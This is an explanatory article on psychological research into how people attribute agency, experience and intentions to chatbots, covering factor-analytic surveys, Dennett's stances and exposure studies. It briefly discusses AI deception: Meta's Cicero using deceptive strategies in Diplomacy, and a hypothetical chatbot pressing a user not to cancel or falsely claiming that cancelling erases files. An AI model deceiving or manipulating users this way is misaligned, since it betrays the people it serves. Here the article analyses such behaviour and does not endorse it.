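# How people judge the agency and intentions of chatbots

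## What mind-perception research measures

Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to another entity, such as a person, a dog, a god or a machine. Psychologists use the term whether or not the attribution is correct. If someone says on a questionnaire that a chatbot can make plans, researchers can study that answer as a fact about the person without settling whether chatbots plan.

Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Companies then train these models further to hold a conversation. People ordinarily take language to express a speaker's beliefs and intentions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent text from a machine therefore strongly encourages users to think there is a mind behind it, even when they know they are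 dealing with a computer.

Most research on mind perception measures two dimensions. Perceived agency is how far people think an entity can plan, act and control itself. Perceived experience is how far people think it can feel things such as pain, pleasure or fear. Both terms come from a one-page paper published in 2007, and many later surveys about robots and chatbots reuse its questions.

### Thirteen characters and eighteen capacities

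For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner put surveys on a public website. Eighteen of the surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as pain, hunger, memory, self-control or planning. Respondents who chose the survey on pain, for example, saw 13 characters two at a time, in all 78 possible pairs, and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Six further surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

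Seven of the characters were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and one machine, a robot called Kismet. In the description reprinted in the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that picked up social signals and responded with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling sounds.

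The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 volunteers who had followed links from other psychology websites. The volunteers were 30 years old on average, 64 per cent were women and 78 per cent were white, so the sample does not represent any country's population.

The surveys gave each character an average score on each capacity. To find out whether people judged the 18 capacities separately, the team used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together. The following example uses invented ratings from 0 to 10.

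| | Feels pain | Feels fear | Makes plans | Controls itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Adult human | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The columns for pain and fear have a correlation above 0.99, as do those for planning and self-control. But a column from one pair correlates with a column from the other at only 0.33 to 0.42. Two scores per entity would therefore preserve almost all the information in the four columns, and factor analysis computes such scores. It also gives each item a *loading* on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two, and gives each factor an *eigenvalue*, which measures how many items' worth of variation it accounts for. In this example the eigenvalues are about 2.74 and 1.25 out of a possible 4, or 69 and 31 per cent of the variation. The researcher then names the factors, for example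 by calling the one that groups pain with fear "experience".

The number of dimensions a study finds depends partly on which entities the researcher put on the list. If we remove the dog and the chatbot, leaving only the rock and the adult, all four columns rise together and the analysis returns one factor, even though nobody's idea of a mind has changed.

Gray and colleagues found two factors in their data. Experience consisted of hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, their own survey of 26 kinds of entity, that the robot Kismet scored moderately on agency, between the chimpanzee and the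 girl, and about the same as the dead woman on experience.

The paper reports that experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation (an eigenvalue of 15.85 out of 18) and agency for 8 per cent (1.46). These figures describe the factors before *rotation*, a step that turns the axes until each one lies close to a cluster of items, so they do not show that agency hardly matters. Before rotation, the largest factor is something like a general scale running from no mind to a full human mind. Squaring and summing the published loadings gives the rotated factors almost equal shares of the variation, about 48 per cent each.

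Many capacities load substantially on both agency and experience. Thought loads 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience, and planning loads 0.82 and 0.55. Self-control, by contrast, loads mainly on agency (0.97, compared with 0.18 on experience). Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, adds that the agency group combines capacities that plainly concern action, such as planning and self-control, with others that do not, such as memory and emotion recognition.

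The personal judgments made the two dimensions well known outside mind-perception research. Respondents chose which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, and their choices correlated far more strongly with perceived agency (0.82) than with perceived experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and only weakly with agency (0.26). Perceived agency is therefore associated with moral agency, the attributed capacity to do right or wrong and to bear responsibility. But the two are different judgments, and the correlations are based on 13 characters.

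### One dimension, two, three or five

Later researchers have found other numbers. *Perceived AGI*, a July 2026 paper on what makes an AI system seem to have a mind, still treats the number as unsettled.

*Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) supports a single dimension, at the low end of the estimates. In its four studies, each with 37 to 156 psychology students, every student rated 40 to 43 entities on every capacity. The entities included a rock, a virus, a court of law, Google and the iPhone's Siri. One dimension accounted for 80 to 85 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The paper also applied nine tests for the number of dimensions, repeating each on 500 resampled versions of the data, and in every study at least eight of the nine indicated one.

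These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The largest factor in the 2007 data, before rotation, was if anything bigger, at 88 per cent of the variation. The dispute is over whether any of the rest should count as a separate factor. Gray and colleagues reported factors with eigenvalues above 1, a common rule of thumb. In a survey of 18 capacities, a factor can pass that test by explaining less than 6 per cent of the variation, but with six capacities it must explain about 17 per cent. Tzelios and colleagues used only six to nine capacities per study because the students had to rate so many entities, and they say a longer list might change the result.

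Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, reversed the 2007 design by having each participant rate only one or two entities on 40 capacities. In the first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 a robot, chosen because people disagree about what either can do. The same three factors appeared in all four studies, the last of which covered 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human. The team called them body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices). Agency and experience were each split across these factors.

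Weisman and colleagues tested whether they had found a third factor only because they asked about 40 capacities instead of 18. They gave the 40 capacities to 549 new participants in the old format, in which each person judged pairs of characters on one capacity, and found two dimensions resembling agency and experience. They interpret this to mean that agency and experience describe how people sort *beings*, while body, heart and mind describe how people sort *capacities*. This interpretation is persuasive up to a point, but Tzelios and colleagues ran a similar check by varying the order of the questions and found one dimension in both orders. They also point out that later work reproduced the three-part structure less well in other countries than in the United States.

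Malle's four studies also mostly found three dimensions, but with different contents: affect, moral and mental regulation, and what he calls reality interaction, which runs from perceiving and knowing to communicating and acting. The old agency dimension had split in two. To decide how many factors to keep, Malle used *parallel analysis*. A computer shuffles the data many times and records how large a factor arises by chance. The analyst then keeps only the factors larger than that. The method still required judgment. When 159 people said which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, parallel analysis indicated three factors, but Malle could not make sense of the groupings and kept five. Affect was now divided into negative and positive feelings, and moral thinking was separate from understanding other people.

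Researchers can also set the number of factors themselves. In one experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, the 2007 items produced three factors, but the researchers instructed the software to extract two, which gave them agency and experience.

The number of dimensions people use to judge minds matters little for a rock, which is low on all of them, or an adult human, who is high on all of them. It matters more for a chatbot, which may seem to reason without seeming to want anything. If people use a single scale, a chatbot that seems better at reasoning should also seem to have more desire. If they use two, it can be high on agency and low on experience. In the 2007 data, "planning" belonged to agency and "desire" to experience, so a chatbot could seem to plan without seeming to desire anything. Goals and desires were also separate in the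 40-capacity studies, where "working toward a goal" was grouped with remembering and seeing, and "having desires" with hunger and pain. "Having intentions" did not fit clearly in either group and loaded to some extent on all three factors. Malle also cites a 2006 study by Kozak, Marsh and Wegner in which doing things on purpose, planning and having goals formed one dimension, and memory and thought formed another.

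A single agency score may not show whether people think a chatbot wants anything. Ladak and colleagues, for instance, measure agency by asking whether an entity can make plans and work towards goals, and whether it can exercise self-control. A respondent could give a chatbot the highest score on both questions and still think it wants nothing.

### Three ways to explain one answer

Besides using rating scales to measure what people think an entity can do, researchers study how people explain what it has just done. This work draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting and explaining behaviour. He introduced them with a chess-playing computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971), but they also apply to chatbots. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she means to cancel her paid subscription to it, and the reply lists four reasons to keep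 the subscription.

Taking the *physical stance* means explaining the reply by the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. Electrical signals encoding her message reached chips that were in a certain state, and the resulting currents caused certain letters to be displayed. Every reply could in principle be explained this way, but nobody could do it in practice, and Dennett thought the same of the chess computer. He reserved the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, such as when a machine does nothing because it has no power.

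Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the hardware and assumes that the system works as its makers designed it. If they know that the company trained the model on sales conversations, or instructed it to mention the benefits of a subscription whenever a user talks of leaving, they can predict the reply. A design explanation may go into more detail, for example that the model computes a probability for each possible next word and that training made some continuations more likely than others. It may mention only the system's function, or it may include the designer's motives, such as the company's wish to keep its subscribers, without attributing them to the machine.

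Someone who takes the *intentional stance* explains the reply by the chatbot's beliefs and desires. They would say that the chatbot believes the user is about to leave, wants her to stay, and chooses the reasons most likely to persuade her. Dennett (1981) describes the procedure in *True Believers*. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals.

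The stances can lead to different expectations. Someone who thinks the chatbot wants to keep the user will expect it to try new arguments if the first four fail, and perhaps to use a warmer tone the next day. Someone who knows about the standing instruction will expect the chatbot to list the benefits whenever the instruction applies and to do nothing special otherwise.

Mechanistic explanations describe how a system is built or trained, or how it computes. They can fall under the physical or the design stance, and researchers draw the line in different places. In a three-video experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assigns the mechanism of text generation to the physical stance, but Dennett places explanations that follow a program's instructions under the design stance.

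A person can take the intentional stance towards a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. In 1971 Dennett said that the choice of stance was pragmatic, and that calling a system intentional did not mean that it "really" had beliefs and desires. A chess player may think of the computer as wanting to protect its queen because no other way of predicting its moves is manageable. By 1981 Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a strategy without metaphysical implications, which fits Dennett's 1971 position better than his 1981 one.

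People can say that something "wants" or "believes" without thinking it has a mind. Dennett's examples include a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, and an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. The electrician did not think lightning had desires, and a user who says a chatbot "wants" her to stay may be speaking the same way. A researcher has to ask further questions to find out.

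### Planning, intending, self-interest and deception

Four judgments about a chatbot are easy to run together, and the evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

A person may think that a system can plan, meaning that it can work out steps towards a goal. A car's route planner does this, but few drivers think it cares about the destination. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for an AI system that pursues goals with some independence, while people set those goals and the system's limits. Someone can believe that a system does this without believing that it has human-like intentions or motives.

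People who attribute intentions to a chatbot think it did something on purpose. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets out a common philosophical view that defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action caused by mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Psychologists use the term more loosely, to include memory and communication. A high agency rating in a survey therefore doesn't prove that people see agency in the philosophical sense.

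*It has interests of its own.* Self-interest is a motive to benefit oneself, as distinct from carrying out the aims of a user or developer. An employee can intend to sell a subscription without gaining anything from the sale. Similarly, a user might think that a chatbot meant to talk her out of cancelling and that only the company profited. The 2007 survey covered 18 capacities, but self-interest was not among them. The closest was desire, which the survey explained as "longing or hoping for things", but a being can hope for things on someone else's behalf.

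*It would deceive to serve those interests.* Strategic deception means causing a false belief on purpose to serve a goal. If the chatbot falsely states that cancelling will erase all the user's files, the cause could be an error in the training data. To call the statement deception, a person has to suppose that the system had the correct facts and had an aim that the false statement would advance. That aim could be the company's, as when a spokesman lies for an employer, so believing that chatbots deceive does not imply believing that they are selfish.

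Specialists also find these attributions hard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which knowing two helps to infer the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal has some desires, such as for food or safety, and reason from there, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. A model that only converses is even harder to judge, because it has no separate conduct to compare with its statements. A man who says that the ice is safe and then walks around the pond shows that he doubts his own claim, but when a chatbot gives contradictory answers in two conversations, observers have only its text, and it is not obvious which answer, if either, reflects what it "believes".

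That last difficulty is changing, since chatbots now also work as agents. They divide a long task into steps, operate other software and carry on for hours without further instructions. Someone who has watched this has different grounds for judging whether chatbots can plan than someone who has only asked one for a recipe, so a rating means little without the date on which people gave it. The publication date is a poor substitute because it can be much later. Chen and colleagues collected their first ratings in November 2024 and presented them at a conference in April 2026.

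## A survey placing chatbots among 26 kinds of thing

The 2007 list of 13 characters included one machine. Ladak and colleagues drew up a list of 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, three of which were chatbots. Their survey gives a rough idea of how much agency people see in a chatbot compared with an ant, a toddler or a corporation.

Participants must have given their ratings between 14 May 2024 and late April 2025, when chatbots mostly answered questions and made conversation. The paper does not date the survey, but it credits one of the images shown to participants partly to a newspaper article of 14 May 2024, and the team presented the results at a conference that opened in late April 2025.

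### What participants saw and rated

The team recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 1,108 people who finished, 975 passed all four attention checks. Each of these 975 rated a random 13 of the 26 entities, so about 490 people rated each entity.

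Participants saw a name, a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity. ChatGPT was described as a chatbot that can converse in text, answer questions and provide information, Replika as a companion with a virtual human-like body, and Wysa as a mental-health chatbot with the body of a penguin. The other AI systems included the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a robot puppy called Jennie, a humanoid robot called Sophia, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car and two programs that play games.

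Participants answered eight questions about each entity on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and the team averaged the answers in pairs to give four scores. The agency score combined self-control with planning and working towards goals. The experience score combined pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants judged how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For the last pair, they judged how much moral concern the entity itself deserves.

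| | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Highest of all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Adult human, 93.72 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Adult human, 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla car, 54.58 | Adult human, 94.28 |

### Between a hard drive and a toddler

All 14 AI systems scored higher on agency than a hard drive and lower than a toddler. ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa ranked roughly in the middle of the 14 and did not differ significantly from one another. Their scores fell somewhere between Jennie's 22 and Cicero's 39. Sophia, the Tesla car and both game-playing programs scored higher than the chatbots, but the gaps were less than half a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary), which is small by the paper's definition.

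Every AI system, including the three chatbots, scored clearly below an ant, a cat and a chimpanzee. The chicken had the lowest agency score of any animal, and five AI systems did not differ significantly from it: Sophia, the Tesla car, the two game players and AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks by itself. None of the chatbots was among these five. Cicero, the highest-scoring AI, was the only one that did not differ significantly from the toddler. In their abstract, Ladak and colleagues place the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants, which is correct but leaves out the chicken and the toddler.

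The comparison with toddlers is less impressive than it sounds, because self-control makes up half of the agency score and toddlers are known for having little of it. Their low score probably reflects this rather than a belief that two-year-olds want or intend very little.

The ant's lead over the chicken is odd too, and the descriptions may explain it. Participants read that ants work together to build nests, find food and defend their colony, and that chickens lay eggs, live in social hierarchies and communicate. Someone who has just read about nest-building has an obvious reason to give a high score for working towards goals. The same applies to AgentGPT. Participants read that it achieves "complex goals" by splitting instructions into subtasks, then rated whether it could work towards goals. It scored a little higher than ChatGPT, although both descriptions mentioned conversation in text.

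Many participants knew little about several of the systems, so the agency score for an unfamiliar program may mostly be a judgment about two sentences of text. ChatGPT is a better case because most people had at least heard of it, but Ladak and colleagues caution that people might answer differently after using the systems.

ChatGPT's experience score did not differ significantly from a rock's or a hard drive's. Replika scored slightly higher, which the team attributes to the emotional way it expresses itself, and Wysa also scored a little above the inanimate objects. Jennie had the highest experience score of the AIs, but it was still far below an ant's.

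So people saw some agency in ChatGPT and almost no capacity to feel. A corporation showed the same pattern more strongly, with an agency score far above that of any AI and a low experience score. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may increasingly come to see AI systems as they see corporations. People readily say that a company looks after its own profits without supposing that it feels pain. We therefore can't infer from a chatbot's low score on pain and pleasure whether people would call it self-interested, and the survey had no question about that.

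### Cicero and its deceptive strategies

Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy, received the highest agency score of the 14 AI systems. Diplomacy players make deals with one another in private and are free to break them, and Cicero plays by exchanging messages with the other players. Participants read that it can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies" to compete with the best human players.

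People may see more agency in a system that deceives. Deliberate deception takes planning, so participants who took "deceptive strategies" literally had good reason to give Cicero a high agency score.

But the description also mentioned that Cicero could negotiate, cooperate and compete with the best humans, and any of these abilities could have raised its score. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, had the second-highest agency score of the programs. Its description mentioned advanced strategies and victories over the best human players, but neither deception nor conversation. Skill at strategy games was evidently enough to bring a program close to the top.

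The pictures probably had little effect. One image of Cicero included dialogue from a 2024 review of AI deception, so some participants may have seen the program lie as well as read that it could. But each entity had three possible pictures, and the team found that ratings hardly depended on which one people saw. The text can't be checked this way, because everyone who rated Cicero read the same two sentences.

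An experiment could separate these explanations by giving half of the participants the same description without the word "deceptive". If that half gave lower agency scores, we would know that learning about deception makes a program seem more agentic. We would still not know whether seeing a lot of agency in an ordinary chatbot also leads people to expect it to deceive. To find out, researchers have to ask people what they expect the chatbot to do, and Ladak and colleagues did not ask about deception.

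Cicero's score for moral agency was surprisingly low. It scored above only Roomba and AlphaZero, while the Tesla car came first and did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people think about the harm a system could do. A car can kill someone, and a companion or mental-health chatbot can damage a vulnerable user, but a program that breaks an agreement in a board game does little harm. Besides, Diplomacy players expect to be lied to, so participants may have regarded Cicero's deception as good play rather than wrongdoing.

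The chatbots' scores fit the explanation about harm. Participants saw about as much agency in Wysa and Replika as in ChatGPT, but rated both significantly higher on moral agency. Their moral agency scores were above those of every animal except the chimpanzee, while ChatGPT's was level with a cat's.

### How far agency predicts moral agency

To measure the connection across all the AI systems, the team fitted a regression, a model that estimates how one rating changes with others. It used 6,893 ratings and allowed each participant and each system to have its own baseline. Leaving those baselines aside, the result was:

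moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

If two otherwise similar people rate the same chatbot and one gives it 10 points more for agency, we should expect that person to rate its moral agency about 2.8 points higher. For 10 more points of experience, the expected difference in moral agency is 2.6 points. The two weights are almost equal, which is surprising if one expects responsibility to depend only on planning and self-control. In the 2007 survey, judgments about who deserved punishment followed perceived agency much more closely than perceived experience.

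Both associations are statistically clear, but they explain little of the difference between one AI and another. Roomba, for example, scored 4.86 on experience and at least 21.85 on agency, the lowest score for any AI, so the equation predicts a moral agency score of at least 38.9. Participants gave it 23.20. The Tesla car scored 54.58, higher than the 47.0 the equation would predict even if the car had matched the highest AI scores for both agency and experience. Together, perceived agency and experience accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency ratings. Familiarity with the system made no significant difference.

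A second model covered all 26 entities and tested whether perceived agency and experience were related to moral agency in the same way for AI systems as for the other entities. Each extra point of agency went with 0.36 more points of moral agency for AI systems and 0.42 more for the other entities. A 50-point difference in perceived agency would therefore go with 18 more points of moral agency for an AI and 21 more for an animal. This difference between AI systems and other entities is statistically significant but small. Experience had a stronger association with moral agency for AI systems (0.10) than for the other entities, where it had practically none (−0.01).

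These weights for AI systems differ from those in the first model, where agency and experience counted about equally. The exact sizes evidently depend on which entities are included in the model, so it would be unwise to rely on them. The second model does support the modest conclusion that when people see more agency in an AI, they also hold it somewhat more responsible, though the increase is a little smaller than for an animal or a person.

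The models also do not establish what causes what. For example, someone who has read about a fatal crash might first decide that a self-driving car deserves blame and then credit it with more control over its actions. Given the wording of the questions, participants who called an AI responsible might also have been thinking partly of its owner or developer. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but, after a supplementary analysis, thought it unlikely to explain their results.

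### One score from two questions

An agency score of 40 can reflect quite different opinions. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate a chatbot. Anna thinks it is good at working out steps towards a goal, such as booking a trip within a budget, but that it always follows its instructions and training. She gives it 80 for planning and 0 for self-control. Ben thinks it has a moderate amount of both and gives it 40 for each. Both sets of ratings produce an agency score of 40, close to Cicero's average.

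Anna sees the chatbot as something like a very capable route planner, and she would be astonished if it refused an instruction to pursue a plan of its own. Ben thinks it has some self-control, so a refusal would surprise him less. A researcher who has only the two averages cannot tell Anna and Ben apart.

Researchers usually justify such an average by saying that the answers to the two questions rise and fall together. They check this with *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how consistently the answers to a set of questions do so. Its maximum is 1, and for the agency questions it was 0.83, which most psychologists would consider good. But that figure covers the whole survey, including rocks, which score low on both questions, and adults, who score high on both. Because of these cases, alpha can be high even if the answers to the two questions differ for chatbots, as the following invented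 averages show.

| | Makes plans | Exercises self-control | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard drive | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chatbot | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Cat | 50 | 45 | 47.5 |
| Adult human | 95 | 90 | 92.5 |

Alpha for this table is 0.92, higher than in the real survey, even though the chatbot's two scores are 50 points apart. The combined score also puts the chatbot below the cat, although these imaginary participants think the chatbot is the better planner. Reporting the two questions separately for each entity would show whether anything like this happened with ChatGPT.

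A chatbot's self-control is also awkward to ask about. In a person, self-control usually means resisting an impulse, such as the urge to shout or to eat another biscuit. Two participants who both think that a chatbot has no impulses might give it opposite ratings, one choosing 0 because it has nothing to resist and the other choosing 100 because it never loses its temper.

### ChatGPT above the animals

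*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) surveyed 529 people and found almost the opposite ranking. On a factor called "Thinking", participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, and below only adults. On the other factor, "Experience", they rated it below everything except robots. Stone also varied the wording of a news story about language models, but this made no difference to the ratings.

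The two surveys agree that ChatGPT ranks far below animals in its capacity to feel. They disagree about the other dimension of mind, on which Ladak and colleagues ranked it below an ant and Stone ranked it above animals generally. If Stone's participants had simply been more generous towards ChatGPT, they might have rated it higher on Experience too. The most obvious explanation is the choice of questions. "Thinking" suggests reasoning and knowledge, while Ladak and colleagues asked about planning and self-control. However, Stone's conference abstract does not list the questions, so this explanation needs other evidence.

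Part of that support comes from Chen and colleagues, whose first study had 470 American adults rate language models from 1 to 7 on 40 capacities. Some had watched a short video about the models beforehand. A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups. The "cognitive" group, which included reasoning, remembering, knowing things and doing computations, averaged 4.60. The "emotional" group, which despite its name also included having intentions, free will, beliefs and thoughts, averaged 1.75. Bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, averaged 1.12.

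Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the cognitive average is 60 and the emotional average is about 12. The same people were judging the same technology, so the whole gap comes from the questions. A researcher would conclude that people see a good deal of agency in language models if they defined it by reasoning and memory, but hardly any if they defined it by intentions and free will. Averaging one typical question from each group would give about 36, which is within the range Ladak and colleagues found for their chatbots. That could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if people treat planning much like reasoning and self-control much like free will.

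Even the word "thinking" is ambiguous. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues gave high marks for reasoning, but "having thoughts" was grouped with intentions and beliefs. They seem to have distinguished solving a problem, which a language model can do, from having thoughts while solving it. A high score on a factor called "Thinking" may therefore mean only that people consider ChatGPT clever.

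These results do not fully explain the reversal, because Chen and colleagues did not ask about animals. Different questions could raise the scores of chatbots and animals equally and leave their order unchanged. For ChatGPT to overtake the animals, questions about knowledge and reasoning must raise its score more than theirs. This is plausible, since an ant can build a nest but cannot explain a historical event, and the older surveys provide a little evidence for it. The 2007 survey included memory, communication and thought among its seven agency capacities, and the robot Kismet scored above a chimpanzee. Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control, and their participants rated every AI far below the chimpanzee, including Sophia, a robot that gives speeches.

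Other research weakens that comparison. Ladak and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone in which all eight AI systems, including Sophia, scored lower on agency than a frog. Kismet may have ranked high in 2007 because of the flattering description of its social skills or the paired-comparison format.

Other differences between the two surveys could also matter. Stone's participants compared ChatGPT with infants, who can do much less than toddlers. Stone presented the results in October 2025, so the participants may have answered a year or more after those of Ladak and colleagues and had more practice with chatbots. The choice of questions is still the best-supported explanation, because it is the only one of these differences shown to move ratings of language models by nearly 50 points out of 100. A direct test would ask the same people both kinds of question about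 ChatGPT, an ant and an infant. If the explanation is right, they should rate ChatGPT above the ant on memory and reasoning and below it on self-control.

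## How conversation with a chatbot changes the ratings

In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, participants judged each system from a name, a picture and two sentences. Someone who has read a chatbot's answers or typed questions to it has more information. The psychologists Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone have studied how this affects people's ratings. They ask people to rate a language model's agency and experience, show them what it can do, and then ask them to rate it again.

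### Ratings before and after a few answers

*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, a preprint dated 26 March 2023, presented their first results about four months after ChatGPT's release. Participants saw three prompts and ChatGPT's responses. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after the exposure. According to the preprint's full title, the effect depended on how prone a person was to anthropomorphize, or see human qualities in nonhuman things.

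*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) extended this work in four experiments with ChatGPT, Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude. Pazhoohi describes the experiments in a Psychology Today column, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's responses and others chatted with it live. Even a brief demonstration raised ratings of agency, but ratings of experience rose only in some cases. Pazhoohi does not give the size of the changes, so it is unclear which rating rose more when both rose.

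It makes sense that conversation would change ratings of agency more reliably than ratings of feeling. Someone who watches a program work through a hard question gets fairly direct evidence about its ability to think, which these studies count as part of agency. The program's answers don't give comparable evidence about feeling, because a program that has learned from human writing can write about joy whether or not it feels any.

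Reading hand-picked examples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. Pazhoohi suggests that this is because many participants used the live chat like a search engine and asked plain factual questions, whereas the examples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. This is plausible and easy to test. If it is right, participants told to ask for a joke or a story should give ratings as high as those who read the examples. It would also mean that researchers can't treat 15 minutes of conversation as the same experience for every participant, since someone who spends the time asking factual questions learns very little about what the system can do.

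### Learning about the chatbot or guessing the hypothesis

Participants in these experiments may change their ratings because they guess what the researchers hope to find, although the obvious explanation is that they learned something about the chatbot and changed their minds. Someone who rates ChatGPT's ability to plan, reads three clever answers and then sees the same question again can easily guess the purpose of the study. Psychologists call cues like these *demand characteristics*. Some people give the answer they think the researchers want, perhaps without noticing. Others repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide a real change.

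A control group can show how much ratings change because people answer the same questions twice. Suppose average agency ratings rise from 40 to 52 among people who read a chatbot's answers, and from 40 to 45 among people who read a weather report instead. Then 5 of the 12 points probably come from answering twice, and the chatbot's answers can account for only about 7. Some of those 7 points may still come from participants guessing that their ratings should go up, which people who read the weather report had less reason to think. A cleaner method is to show the answers to a random half of the participants and have everyone rate the chatbot once.

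Chatting with a chatbot sometimes changed ratings less than reading examples of its output did. This is some evidence that participants weren't just guessing the hypothesis and giving the researchers the answers they wanted, since they would presumably have done that in both cases. But a set of impressive examples makes the hypothesis easier to guess than a conversation the participant steers, so guessing could also explain the difference.

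In a companion study, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone asked people to rate their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human each was. The study had 133 participants with an average age of 40, according to a summary by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist's newsletter. Participants read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions and then gave the ratings again. This time they rated their own agency and experience higher, but considered both less uniquely human.

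The second result is roughly what we would expect if people had learned that a machine could do some of what they do, although it's odd that the result extended to feeling, since answering difficult questions is little evidence of feeling. The rise in self-ratings is more puzzling, because reading a chatbot's answers for a few minutes doesn't make anyone better at planning or feeling pain. The newsletter suggests that people may protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves. The scale may also have come to mean something different. A woman who rates her capacity to feel at 70 out of 100 when she compares herself with other people might rate it at 85 when she compares herself with a machine.

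If so, ratings can change even when people have learned nothing about what they are rating, and the same could happen when they rate a chatbot. However, the self-ratings count against the simplest version of the explanation that participants guessed what the researchers wanted. Participants would have had to guess that the researchers wanted them to rate themselves higher and human uniqueness lower, which is much less obvious than that a chatbot should seem cleverer after a demonstration.

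A before-and-after comparison also fails if the question changes in between. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum, and had them talk for 15 minutes to Jackie, a companion the researchers had created on the app Replika. Participants rated the mental capacities of AI in general before the conversation and Jackie's afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agency was 4.24 before and 3.92 after, while experience hardly differed (2.31 and 2.29). The small drop in agency doesn't show that the conversation changed anyone's mind, because participants could have thought all along that AI in general plans better than one companion app.

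The paper's other figures show the opposite change. Banks and Li gave each participant one of two descriptions of Jackie. When they calculated the change in each person's agency rating, they found an average rise of 0.22 points in one group and 0.52 in the other. Some participants' ratings were missing from one survey or the other, but those participants would have to be very unusual to explain the discrepancy. We can't tell from the study, which was mainly about companionship, whether 15 minutes with Jackie made her seem more or less of an agent.

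### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

Outside the laboratory, people choose how much to use a chatbot and what to say to it. In an early survey of such users, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how often they used ChatGPT, whether it could be conscious, and whether it had other capacities such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions. According to *Is AI conscious?*, a University of Waterloo press release about the survey, two thirds of the participants thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so.

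The "two thirds" includes everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, since any such answer counted as granting some consciousness. In a follow-up, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) used the same scale to survey 410 American adults in July and August 2024. Again, most participants (57 per cent) chose a number above 1, but half of all participants chose 6 or lower. Most people in this sample were unwilling to rule out consciousness completely, but their answers don't show that they believed in it.

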